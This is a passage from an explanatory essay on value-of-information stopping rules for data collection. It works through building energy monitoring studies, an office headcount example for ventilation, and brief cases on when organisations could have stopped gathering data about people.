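Suppose the manager of the four-part building switches on a backup generator when expected energy use exceeds 120 units. With the weather and equipment measured, today's forecast is 100. The occupants' share typically varies by 4 units, so an occupancy reading would change the decision only if it showed their share to be more than 20 units above its expected level, five times the typical variation. The chance of that is less than one in a million. The reading would still provide 2.04 bits of information about energy use, so a system that only maximises information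 gain would take it, and would keep measuring until nothing on its list could add any information or it ran out of money. On a day with a forecast of 118, the occupancy reading could easily change the decision, so the manager might use the sensor only on days like that.

The rule restricts measurement less when the decision is the forecast itself, because almost any reading changes a forecast a little. The system then needs a penalty for measuring to weigh against each small improvement.

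### Large uncertainty, small value

*Quantifying the benefit of load uncertainty reduction* (Langtry and Choudhary, 2024) shows that uncertainty can be large even when reducing it has little value. The study simulated the planning of solar panels, batteries and a grid connection for a district of five Cambridge University buildings. Uncertainty about the buildings' electricity use could change operating costs by about 30% in either direction, and data from hourly monitoring could change the best size for the equipment by about 20%. Both figures seem to justify monitoring.

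But the better design would reduce total costs by only 1.27% on average, or £284,000 out of £22.4 million. The district would lose more than that in savings by waiting for the data before installing anything. For a single building, the information was worth £99,000, while each year of delay would cost £145,000.

Learning only when each building used its electricity was worth nothing, so detailed modelling of the occupants' routines wouldn't have helped by itself. Learning only the average use was worth £156,000, and monthly bills already provide a good estimate of that. These figures are rough. The raw estimate for timing was −£141,000, but a value of information can't be negative, so the researchers set it to zero.

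The timing, peak and average of electricity use were worth a total of £186,000 when valued separately, but £284,000 when valued together. Software that checks one measurement at a time could therefore stop measuring too early.

Measurement may still be needed for other decisions after it stops for one. The buildings would still need live meters to run their batteries. Monitoring also considerably narrowed the range of likely costs, which might help the district borrow money, but the calculation didn't count this possible benefit. Langtry and Choudhary caution that their conclusion may not hold for other districts.

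### When the rule says to count people

Value of information can also favour measuring people. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) models an office with 0 to 100 people and five possible ventilation rates. More ventilation uses more electricity but prevents infections and sick leave. Without a headcount, the best fixed rate leads to an average cost of £138 a day, which a perfect headcount would lower to £117.

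The count is therefore worth £21 a day, or about £153,000 over 20 years of daily use. The article gives £850,000, which seems to be roughly what the office would still spend over that time rather than what it would save. Even £153,000 could easily justify a people counter. The value depends on the assumptions, however, and rises sharply as the infection rate goes from 1% to 2%.

The stopping rule still limits how much detail the office needs. If every headcount from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the exact number has 6.7 bits of entropy, but choosing among five ventilation rates requires at most 2.3 bits. A sensor that reported only which of five ranges the headcount was in could save the full £21. A system that maximised information about the headcount would still collect the exact number.

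### Which cases would have stopped sooner

The rule might well have favoured a reliable presence detector over a camera at the Tsinghua laboratory. Under the same rule, Transport for London would have had to ask which signs, timetables or travel advice another month of route data might change. It would still need current readings to show how crowded stations are, but it might struggle to justify keeping individual device records for two years.

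Meta could have stopped recording routine tasks once new examples no longer improved its models, though it would first have had to test whether they still did. A test car could stop probing a driver once either answer would lead to the same manoeuvre. Chen and colleagues' car already nearly does this.

The rule would have protected people least at UPS and in San Diego's police investigations, because the readings did change what supervisors and detectives decided.
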